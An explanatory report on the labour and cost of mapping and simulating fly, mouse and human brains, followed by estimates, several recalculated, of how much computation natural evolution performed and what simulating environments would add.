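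Much of the effort in simulating an organism can go into imaging its brain, as it did for the male fly connectome that hobbyists later connected to video games. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes running seven electron microscopes for 13 months to produce an image of 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres wide. The Janelia research campus had already spent nearly a decade refining the microscopy so that it could run continuously for that long, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026).

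A neural network then traced the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Mineault reports that the earlier map of a female fly's brain took 33 person-years. That map has 139,255 proofread neurons, according to FlyWire, the project behind it. That is about 28 minutes each (own arithmetic), so the two maps took similar labour per neuron.

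Both maps would have been impractical with older software. *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*, a 2020 news article, cites an estimate by the Janelia biologist Gerald Rubin that mapping a whole fly brain with the automated tracing methods of 2004 would have taken 250 people two decades. That is 5,000 person-years, more than 100 times the labour that went into the male map (own arithmetic).

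Even a proofread map has gaps. In Berg and colleagues' map, 94% of the sending sites that software detected are on proofread neurons, but only 42% of the receiving sites are. Just 40% of the detected connections have both ends on proofread neurons. Closing these gaps would take more labour.

### Why a mouse is so much harder

Tracing programs make two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins pieces of different neurons. A proofreader looks for both by scrolling through the images. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and has many more branches, and the program can make a mistake at each one. A single split near the cell body can disconnect every branch beyond it.

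A mouse brain also has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 10,000 times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. It therefore has about 20 times as much tissue to search per neuron (own arithmetic).

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would take. Schons gives its main figures:

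- Imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years.
- The images would fill about 500 petabytes.
- Human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion.
- The whole project could take up to 17 years.

The proofreading figure comes to $100–300 per neuron, which would pay for far less than 40 hours of work. Schons also estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain (own arithmetic). The estimates range over a factor of ten, but in all of them proofreading costs far more than imaging.

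Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system released in 2025, is designed to reduce the human proofreading needed to reconstruct neurons. Its neural network learned the shapes of real neurons, including how they branch and curve, from thousands of human-checked examples. The network scores whether joining two fragments would produce a plausible neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, with a throughput of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

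An 80-fold saving would cut Wellcome's $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million, roughly the cost of the imaging. Even with that saving, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 3,700 person-years if the throughput refers to an hour of a person's time (own arithmetic).

Other methods could reduce the cost of imaging. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. With these methods and PATHFINDER, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, although later in the same essay the estimate for a first one is in the "low hundreds of millions". Multiplying the $100 million figure by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for a first human connectome.

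These figures assume that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, and it hasn't yet. Google has since improved PATHFINDER by also training it on synthetic neurons. But Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone*, Google's announcement of the male fly map, that a fly brain still requires years of human effort to verify and annotate. The US National Institutes of Health are funding a larger test, a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

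### What the wiring leaves open

A connectome shows "how information could flow from A to B", as the neuroscientist Jakob Macke put it in a story on Michigan Public (2024), but not which route the brain actually uses. To simulate the flow, a modeller needs several things that electron microscope images don't show directly:

- **Synaptic strength.** Two neurons may share ten synapses, but the images don't show how much current each one passes or how long the signal takes.
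- **Ion channels.** The mix of channels in a neuron's membrane determines how easily it fires and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. Neurons of the same shape can differ in this.
- **Receptors and neuromodulators.** The effect of a transmitter depends on the receptors that receive it, and neuromodulators can change it while the wiring stays the same.

Even a fairly simple neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, according to Schons. At that rate, the 166,700 neurons in the male fly map would have between 17 million and 1.7 billion (own arithmetic). Shiu and colleagues fitted only one parameter for their fly brain. Missing parameter values explain some of the fly models' failures, such as the memory centre that never stopped firing.

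Researchers can estimate unknown parameters by adjusting them until the model does what the animal does. Macke and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system using its measured wiring, then trained the unknown parameters on a motion-detection task. This takes computation instead of laboratory work, but the model may perform the task equally well with different sets of parameter values.

Recordings of the real neurons narrow the choice, though often not to one answer. Suppose neuron C receives signals from A and B, and its firing rate follows (own example):

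c = p·a + q·b

Here a, b and c are the three firing rates, and p and q are unknown strengths. If A and B always fire at the same rate, the equation becomes c = (p + q)·a, so a recording reveals only the sum of p and q. If the sum is 3, then p = 1 and q = 2 fits the data perfectly, but so does p = 5 and q = −2, which would mean that B inhibits C. The two models predict different firing rates for C if B alone stops firing.

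Knowing B's transmitter might rule out the second answer, but p = 2 and q = 1 would still fit. Neither a longer recording of the same kind nor a faster computer would help. An experimenter could find p directly by making A fire while B was silent.

### Recording and interfering

Perturbation experiments test how neurons affect one another. In optogenetics, researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off, then observe how other neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this across an entire small nervous system, such as the worm's. Activating each of its 302 neurons in turn would test about 91,000 ordered pairs (own arithmetic), many of which would show no response. Neurons may also act differently in combination, so testing them one at a time could miss some effects.

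Recording the responses is difficult even in a worm. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is immobilised, and less than a third while it crawls. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current tracking program can follow.

Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex some 20 times a second, giving 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that the whole brain would need 14 billion, or 700 times as many. According to the summary of the 2025 report, data acquisition grows roughly fivefold per decade, which would close the gap in about forty years. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, which would close it in 24 years (own arithmetic). Both figures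 are optimistic, because most of a mouse's brain lies too deep for these microscopes to image.

The most useful data combine activity and wiring from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain say a preliminary version of the combined data is now public. Modellers can fit a model to part of such a recording and check the model's predictions against the rest.

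Schons expects that modellers of brains larger than about a cubic millimetre will increasingly infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Expansion microscopy could supply many of the molecular labels. Researchers don't know whether the inference works, and small animals are the best place to test this because the inferred values can be checked against recordings.

### People and money

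The summary of the 2025 report concludes that the main barrier to better brain models is "not hardware or algorithms" but a lack of experimental data. The worm and the fly strongly support this, since simulations of both run on cheap computers but are still inaccurate. The case is weaker for mammals, because memory and communication also limit their simulations. It is also odd to rule out algorithms, since better ones are one of the main ways to get more data. Tracing programs have already saved thousands of person-years of labour.

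The summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly, a bee or a small fish, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Mapping the wiring would be a small part of this, since one fly connectome costs about $14 million at $100 per neuron. The rest would pay for work such as recordings, molecular labels and repeated measurements in several animals. Schons thinks an accurate model of this size could be ready in three to eight years.

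Schons's estimates for larger brains are much less certain. A first mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. But both could easily cost ten times as much and take longer, by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The models would be generic because they would combine data from many individuals.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. They write in their summary that those focused specifically on it would fit in one workshop room, and they tell funders that they could have an "outsized impact". The estimates come from people who want the field to grow, and no large emulation project has yet tested the budgets. Still, a field this small could plausibly have left useful experiments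 undone for lack of staff.

### What AI agents change

In September 2026 Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected the male fly connectome to the game *Minecraft* with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. This was two days after the map appeared in the journal *Cell*, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology news story. Jessica Paquette, another developer, posted a fly playing *Super Mario 64* four days after the map's publication. On a code page quoted by Gizmodo (2026), Paquette describes the code as "100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning the AI model wrote it from instructions in ordinary language. The map, by contrast, came out of what Januszewski and Jain call a "decade-long partnership" between Google and Janelia.

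The two days separate two publications and don't measure how long Smith worked. HHMI Janelia had announced the connectome eleven months earlier in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and Berg and colleagues' preprint from the same month already offered the raw data for download.

Much of the software also existed. HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* explains how to fetch a neuron's connections with a few lines of Python, and the full table of connections is a 1.1-gigabyte file. Shiu and colleagues had published a simple method for turning such a table into a working network, and *Minecraft* supplied the virtual world. The remaining work was mostly writing code to join these parts. According to the Chinese story, this would once have taken a professional team months. Most of the game demonstrations still lacked a full loop from sensation to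 movement, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Even so, an individual can now do in days what recently took a company or a group of volunteers. The labour saved is small compared with the labour of making the map. If five engineers would have needed six months, an AI agent that did all their work would save 2.5 person-years, about 5% of the combined labour of proofreading and programming (own arithmetic). Agents are more useful to researchers who already have the data, who can use them to build many versions of a model, try different neuron types or fitting methods, and run the scrambled-wiring tests that the first fly demonstrations lacked.

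Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process to the same degree. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue takes as long as the chemistry requires, the steps have to happen in order, and many of the skills take years of lab work to learn. AI may still help plan experiments and run equipment. So far, its largest saving in this field has come from tracing neurons.

When software takes less effort to write, it is also easier to produce a model that looks right. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation, and they want emulations tested on behaviour and responses to perturbation as well as on predictions of neural activity. The zebrafish team has published a benchmark for predicting neural activity, but the other tests need experiments that nobody has done on most animals.

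## How much computation did evolution perform?

Anyone who wanted to evolve an intelligent creature on a computer could skip most of the measurements described in the last section, because selection would find the wiring by trial and error. But the search would take a great deal of computation. Researchers have estimated how much by calculating how many FLOP a computer would need to imitate the nervous systems of the animals that have lived on Earth.

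Evolution doesn't perform floating-point operations, so every estimate depends on a chosen conversion. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call theirs "very weird". They also warn against confusing the computation evolution took to produce human intelligence with the computation engineers would need to do something similar with modern tools. Counting the neurons of past animals helps estimate evolution's total much more than it helps estimate what engineers would need.

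### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms. Their 2012 estimate goes as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there are 10^24 insect neurons. This is deliberately high. A honeybee has almost 10^6 neurons, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
3. Multiplying by ten allows for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), which brings the total to 10^25 neurons.
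4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a Hodgkin-Huxley model. Dividing the neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude. A model that lumps neurons together needs two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple one.
5. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than real time.

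Humans add little to the neuron count. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, with under 10^18 neurons in total, which is less than a ten-millionth of the 10^25 neurons counted.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end follows from their inputs: 10^25 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 10^4 for the compartments × 10^9 for the speed-up is about 10^44. The low end doesn't follow, because the least demanding model they mention takes 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 is 10^34, a thousand times the published figure. Reaching 10^31 would mean simulating each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes (own arithmetic), so the published figure is probably a mistake.

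The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress at the pace of the time would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer then reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and commodity computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and just reach the published low end of 10^31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion is therefore true of the corrected low end but not quite of the published one (own arithmetic).

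A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range converts to totals of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The correction raises the lower end to 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

The corrected range still covers ten orders of magnitude, all because of the choice of neuron model. Using the very simple model for every neuron gives 3 × 10^44 FLOP, and using Hodgkin-Huxley gives 4 × 10^47 (own arithmetic).

### Counting worms

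In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when companies could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to guess how much computation the training might take. The evolution anchor requires the most computation.

*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation in full. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most animals alive at any time since then were tiny, so she takes the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. The nematode population today is somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22, and she assumes that 10^21 such animals were always alive, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

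10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra checked whether large brains would change the answer. Today's 7 billion or so people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the nematodes' 10^25. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. Ten million people living for 300,000 years would contribute about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor (own arithmetic). The anchor is therefore almost entirely an estimate of the computation done by nematodes' nervous systems. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that the forecast treats all other animals as a rounding error. It also gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

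Leaving insects out of the estimate is harder to justify than leaving people out. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that insects have 10^24 neurons in total, about three times as many as the nematodes in Cotra's estimate, which have about 3 × 10^23 if each has the 302 of *C. elegans*.

With the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 total is about 3,000 times Cotra's, because they count 33 times as many neurons, assign 30 times as many FLOP/s to each, and run the simulation for three times as long (own arithmetic).

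### How far the anchor moves

The 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is the easiest of Cotra's three inputs to question. It works out at 33 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about 12,000 for her human figure (own arithmetic). Human neurons have far more synapses, which accounts for most of the gap. The worm has roughly 7,000 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s is a little over one operation per synapse per second. An event-driven program would need about that much if each synapse received one spike a second.

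With integrate-and-fire neurons, the earlier time-step estimate for a worm comes to 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s for 1-millisecond steps and 1.2 × 10^7 FLOP/s for 0.1-millisecond steps, which is 120 to 1,200 times Cotra's rate. Most worm neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so an event-driven program would have few separate events to process.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as Cotra has them (own arithmetic).

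| Change to the anchor | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 10^20 or 10^22 animals | 10^40 or 10^42 |
| 600 million years without rounding | 2 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons, at 33 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^42 |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, 1-millisecond steps | 10^43 |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, 0.1-millisecond steps | 10^44 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 2 × 10^46 |

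Updating every synapse at every step as well would multiply the integrate-and-fire totals by about seven.

Better censuses of soil animals would not improve the estimate much, because the number of animals is uncertain by a factor of about ten in each direction, while the choice of neuron model changes the total by more than five orders of magnitude. The right model depends on the purpose. If the aim is only to perform the functions of a worm's nervous system, 10^4 FLOP/s might be plenty, because a program that updates 302 neurons thousands of times a second probably does a lot of arithmetic that doesn't affect the worm's behaviour. But nobody has evolved brains from a model that uses so little computation and shown that selection can improve them the way it improved real ones.

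### What sunlight could have paid for

A different approach is to ignore the neurons and start from energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 3 × 10^-21 joules. If computing erases bits, the energy available limits how much computing can be done.

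The researcher Ege Erdil applied this to the whole planet. As Ahuja and Schmidt lay out the calculation, the Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, nearly all of it from sunlight. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, that would pay for 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then makes four rough deductions:

- two to three orders of magnitude because each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures
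- four to five because real systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum
- two to three because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at 300 kelvin, not 3

These deductions leave about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. They add up to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning could give anything from 10^43 to 10^46 (own arithmetic). The forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* describes 10^45 only as "sufficiently big to be safe".

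The second deduction suits neurons better than the rest of a cell. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, expects neurons to be very far from the limit because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. But he puts protein synthesis only about two orders of magnitude above the limit, and Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* cites work that puts it within a factor of ten of the limit. If building proteins counts as computation, Erdil's deduction of four to five orders of magnitude is too large.

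Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. A whole body, measured by food intake, uses about 100 watts, or 10^-13 joules per FLOP. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind their estimates, divides the energy available to the Earth by the energy per FLOP. They argue that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, because much of the sunlight only warms the air or reflects back into space. The results should therefore be upper bounds. They report 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 at the body's, both slightly below Cotra's anchor.

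These figures don't follow from their stated inputs. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. At the brain's efficiency of 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, that is enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published figure. At the body's efficiency, it is enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The published 6 × 10^40 FLOP would use only 300 years of sunlight at the brain's efficiency (own arithmetic). Unless the calculation includes another large deduction, the published bounds are far too low and don't support the anchor as they seem to. Ahuja and Schmidt published their summary as a draft and warned that they might not have checked it fully.

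Most sunlight never reaches a living thing, so it makes more sense to start with the energy that life captures. In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield estimates that photosynthesis captures about 3,000 exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules) a year, roughly half of it in the sea. For the time before plants colonised the land, about 390 million years ago, he counts only the sea's 1,500 EJ a year. By his figures, life captured about 2 × 10^30 joules in the last billion years. At the efficiency of a human brain, that would be enough for 10^44 FLOP. If animals received a tenth of this energy and their nervous systems used 5% of that, the nervous systems' share would be enough for 5 × 10^41 FLOP (own arithmetic, with guessed shares).

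This estimate is within a factor of ten of Cotra's total, even though its method doesn't count worms. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both calculations assume a low rate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, so it can't confirm that rate.

### Do the energy bounds limit the right thing?

An energy bound limits how much computing nervous systems could have done, but not how many FLOP a computer needs to simulate them, because molecules collide and fold without any arithmetic, while a simulation has to calculate each movement. A bacterium runs on about 10^-12 watts, enough to erase 3 × 10^8 bits a second at Landauer's minimum. Simulating its atoms in real time takes about 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, or 10^19 times as many operations (own arithmetic).

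Erdil's 10^45 FLOP and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^51, therefore don't contradict each other. A computer that calculated the voltage in thousands of segments of every neuron might well need a million times more operations than the neurons themselves could be said to perform. Wolpert similarly argues that the brain's biochemistry directly carries out some steps that are hard to reproduce in silicon.

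Ahuja and Schmidt concede that simulating the Earth might take more energy than the Earth ever received. A leading current chip does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts, or 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, even Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 25,000 years (own arithmetic).

### Winfield's energy bill

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, estimated the cost of artificial evolution in energy from the start. He wanted to challenge the assumption that it would do the hard work of creating human-level AI. He writes the energy needed to evolve a creature as

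E = g·p·e

where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

He starts from a typical experiment in evolutionary robotics. A population of 100 simulated robots, each with a neural network very roughly the size of a worm's, evolves for 1,000 generations. This takes about 10 hours on a workstation and uses about 9,000 kilojoules. Evolving a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy, and probably more, because complicated creatures take longer to test.

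In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield estimates that simulating and testing one human-equivalent creature would take around 0.1 EJ. He then multiplies by a million, a factor he describes as "very optimistically" chosen, to account for population, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs. The total is 100,000 EJ, or about 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ per year.

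Winfield may have counted some of this twice. Multiplying the 9,000 kilojoules by 10^10 gives about 0.1 EJ, but the 9,000 kilojoules already covers 100,000 robots. If he got his 0.1 EJ this way, one creature would take 100,000 times less energy, and the whole project would need about 1 EJ, less than a day of the world's energy use (own arithmetic). Longer tests would raise the total by an unknown amount.

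On current chips, Winfield's 100,000 EJ would power about 10^35 FLOP (own arithmetic). This is a millionth of the evolution anchor, even though Winfield offers his figure as a reason to doubt that artificial evolution is practical. The anchor is larger because it includes all the trials in natural evolution, while Winfield assumes that about a million might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom cite one rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth.

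Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. His upper bound, 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, is all the energy photosynthesis has captured since it began. His lower bound counts only our direct ancestors, from single cells to early humans, with populations as small as 1,000 at a time. He gives this as 8,000 EJ, although the entries in his table multiply out to about 800 EJ (own arithmetic). The bounds are at least nine orders of magnitude apart because nobody knows how much of the rest of life had to exist for humans to evolve. For instance, our ancestors ate plants and insects, and many of those plants needed insects to pollinate them.

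The same uncertainty affects the neuron counts. Suppose only our own ancestors mattered, with 10,000 alive at a time and each having as many neurons as a mouse. Simulating them for 600 million years at the simplest level of detail would take about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the anchor (own arithmetic). But the simulation would leave out every predator, rival and parasite that shaped them, so it seems very unlikely to produce anything like a human.

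### What the neuron counts leave out

Life existed for about three billion years before the first neuron. In that time evolution produced the genetic code, the cell's energy supply and cells with nuclei. Shulman and Bostrom leave all this out because engineers can run computers on mains electricity and don't need to evolve a way for cells to get energy, even if molecular evolution took up a large part of all selection. They note, however, that the computer scientist Eric Baum sees some of the early work as relevant to AI, because the way genomes are organised gives later evolution a good representation to search with.

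Including that earlier period would add far more computation than any estimate based on counting neurons. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If simulating each one took as much computation as the 2012 whole-cell model, up to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, simulating that many for three billion years would take about 10^58 FLOP. A program that only copied their DNA, without simulating their chemistry, would still need about 10^46 FLOP, assuming that each cell divides once a year and copies a million letters at one operation per letter (own arithmetic).

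These estimates also leave out bodies. Simulating the physics of a walking fly takes up to 10^11 FLOP/s, so simulating the mechanics of 10^19 insect bodies for a billion years would take up to 3 × 10^46 FLOP. That is about a hundred times the 2012 total that assumes very simple neurons. If the simulation had to include the chemistry of every cell, the nematodes in Cotra's estimate alone would need 2 × 10^55 FLOP (own arithmetic).

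Simulating development adds a lot of computation even when the model is crude. Growing a worm from simple cell agents takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP by the earlier estimate. Running its nervous system at Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP over a three-week life, so growing the body takes about 20 times as much computation (own arithmetic). With integrate-and-fire neurons, running the nervous system would take more computation than growing the body. These figures exclude the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

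In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, the physicist Kurian objects that estimates based on neurons exclude every organism without them. He conjectures a far larger number for the elementary logical operations that all eukaryotic life (organisms whose cells have nuclei) could have performed, roughly 10^60 according to ZME Science. He bases this conjecture on quantum mechanics, the speed of light and an experiment on how protein fibres emit light. The figure is a theoretical capacity that rests on a disputed idea about what cells do with light, and an elementary operation is not a FLOP, so it can't be used to estimate how much computation a simulation would need.

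### The estimates beside the computers of 2026

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in about two seconds. Companies now rarely publish such figures, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs kept that pace, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, which those nervous systems would perform in about five minutes (own arithmetic).

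The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw roughly a gigawatt. If a gigawatt powers a million leading chips, they can do 10^21 FLOP/s at full speed. One such data centre would need about three trillion years to perform the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor, more than 200 times the age of the universe (own arithmetic).

The table gives each total and the rate needed to complete it in one year. The conversions and the rows marked "recalculated" are this report's own arithmetic.

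| What the figure covers | Total (FLOP) | Rate to finish in one year (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 training, 2020 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^15 |
| GPT-4 training | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Largest training runs of 2026, extrapolated | 3 × 10^27 | 10^20 |
| Gigawatt data centre running for a year | 3 × 10^28 | 10^21 |
| Evolving human-equivalent AI, converted from 100,000 EJ | 10^35 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Sunlight at a human body's efficiency, as published | 2 × 10^40 | 6 × 10^32 |
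| Sunlight at a human brain's efficiency, as published | 6 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Evolution anchor with integrate-and-fire neurons | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^35 to 3 × 10^36 |
| Energy from photosynthesis at a brain's efficiency | 10^44 | 3 × 10^36 |
| Neuron count of 2012, as published | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^31 to 10^44 |
| Neuron count of 2012, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^34 to 10^44 |
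| Landauer's minimum with deductions | 10^45 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Sunlight at a human body's efficiency, recalculated | 4 × 10^46 | 10^39 |
| Sunlight at a human brain's efficiency, recalculated | 2 × 10^47 | 6 × 10^39 |
| Chemistry of every cell in 10^21 nematodes | 2 × 10^55 | 6 × 10^47 |
| Chemistry of all bacteria for three billion years | 10^58 | 3 × 10^50 |

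## How much would simulating the environment add to the cost of rerunning evolution?

Nearly all the estimates in the last section cover nervous systems and nothing else, so the simulated animals have nothing to eat and nowhere to walk. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* objects to this omission. The argument has five steps:

1. The evolution anchor counts the computation needed to imitate neurons, about 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at one time.
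2. What a neuron does next depends on the stimuli that reach it.
3. Those stimuli come from a world, which includes other animals.
4. Nobody can compute how the neurons behave without also computing that world.
5. The anchor is therefore too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. One can estimate how much computation it takes to update a worm's 302 neurons without knowing which of them will be active, and the anchor is only an estimate of that kind. But a program that actually updates them needs inputs. The fifth step needs more support, because simulating the world might take very little computation. Sempere accepts Cotra's count of worms and admits not knowing how large the error is.

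The low end of Sempere's range is the video game *Minecraft*, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That figure is the sum of the peak speeds of the recommended processor (4 × 10^10) and graphics card (5 × 10^11), so the game itself uses less. The high end is an Earth-sized planet, modelled in as much detail as weather models give the atmosphere. Sempere thinks this might vastly exceed the power of current supercomputers. He cites a £1.2 billion machine, built solely for atmospheric prediction, that reaches 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

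Even that machine's speed is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^25 FLOP/s that the anchor already includes for neurons (own arithmetic). The objection therefore matters only if rerunning evolution requires a great many *Minecraft*-sized worlds, or one simulated in much finer detail than a weather model.

### Why Cotra left the environment out

Cotra assumed that running an AI model takes far more computation than running the environment it trains in, and her formula has no term for the environment. The assumption is clearly right for a model that works only with text, code, images, audio or video, since its environment is a stream of stored data. She also thought that some abstract mathematical worlds might take very little computation and still be rich enough to produce extremely intelligent agents. She considered such worlds likely to be sufficient but wasn't confident.

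Cotra was less sure about a model that has to learn in a world with complex physics or other creatures, but she still expected the model to take most of the computation. As she understood it, programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. Those programs still played far from perfectly, so larger ones could keep improving in the same games. If several agents had to interact, they could all be copies of one model.

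These reasons apply better to large artificial networks than to evolution. Doubling an estimate as rough as Cotra's makes no practical difference, but the rough equality in computation between player and game comes from programs far larger than a worm's nervous system. Copies of one model also can't replace a predator and its prey, because the two have different bodies and selection favors different traits in each.

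One reader of Sempere's post found the assumption much harder to justify for the evolution anchor than for Cotra's other anchors, which assume training environments like today's. Another replied that the evolution anchor could just as well describe an AI that plays fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

The environment's share of the computation can also change as software improves. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed 30%. If AI models became three times as efficient every year and physics engines didn't improve, the ratio of the environment's computation to the model's would grow about 240-fold in five years (own arithmetic).

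### A graphics card for every ten metres

The most detailed reply in the comments on Sempere's post asks how good a world would fit within the anchor's margin of error:

1. The neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s. Adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment raises the total by 40%, which is a rounding error in an estimate this uncertain.
2. Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets about 10^10 FLOP/s.
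3. A square ten metres on each side gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, which the commenter compares to a high-end graphics card.

That seems enough to simulate fairly detailed physics across the whole planet, including the oceans. The commenter adds that the planet could be a tenth of Earth's size with more habitable land, and that the computer could do less computation for empty areas.

The allowance looks much smaller when divided among the animals. With 10^21 worms spread evenly over the planet, each square holds about 200 million of them, and each worm gets about 4,000 FLOP/s for its body and surroundings (own arithmetic). Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP/s, the speed of a modest graphics card, would raise the anchor by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

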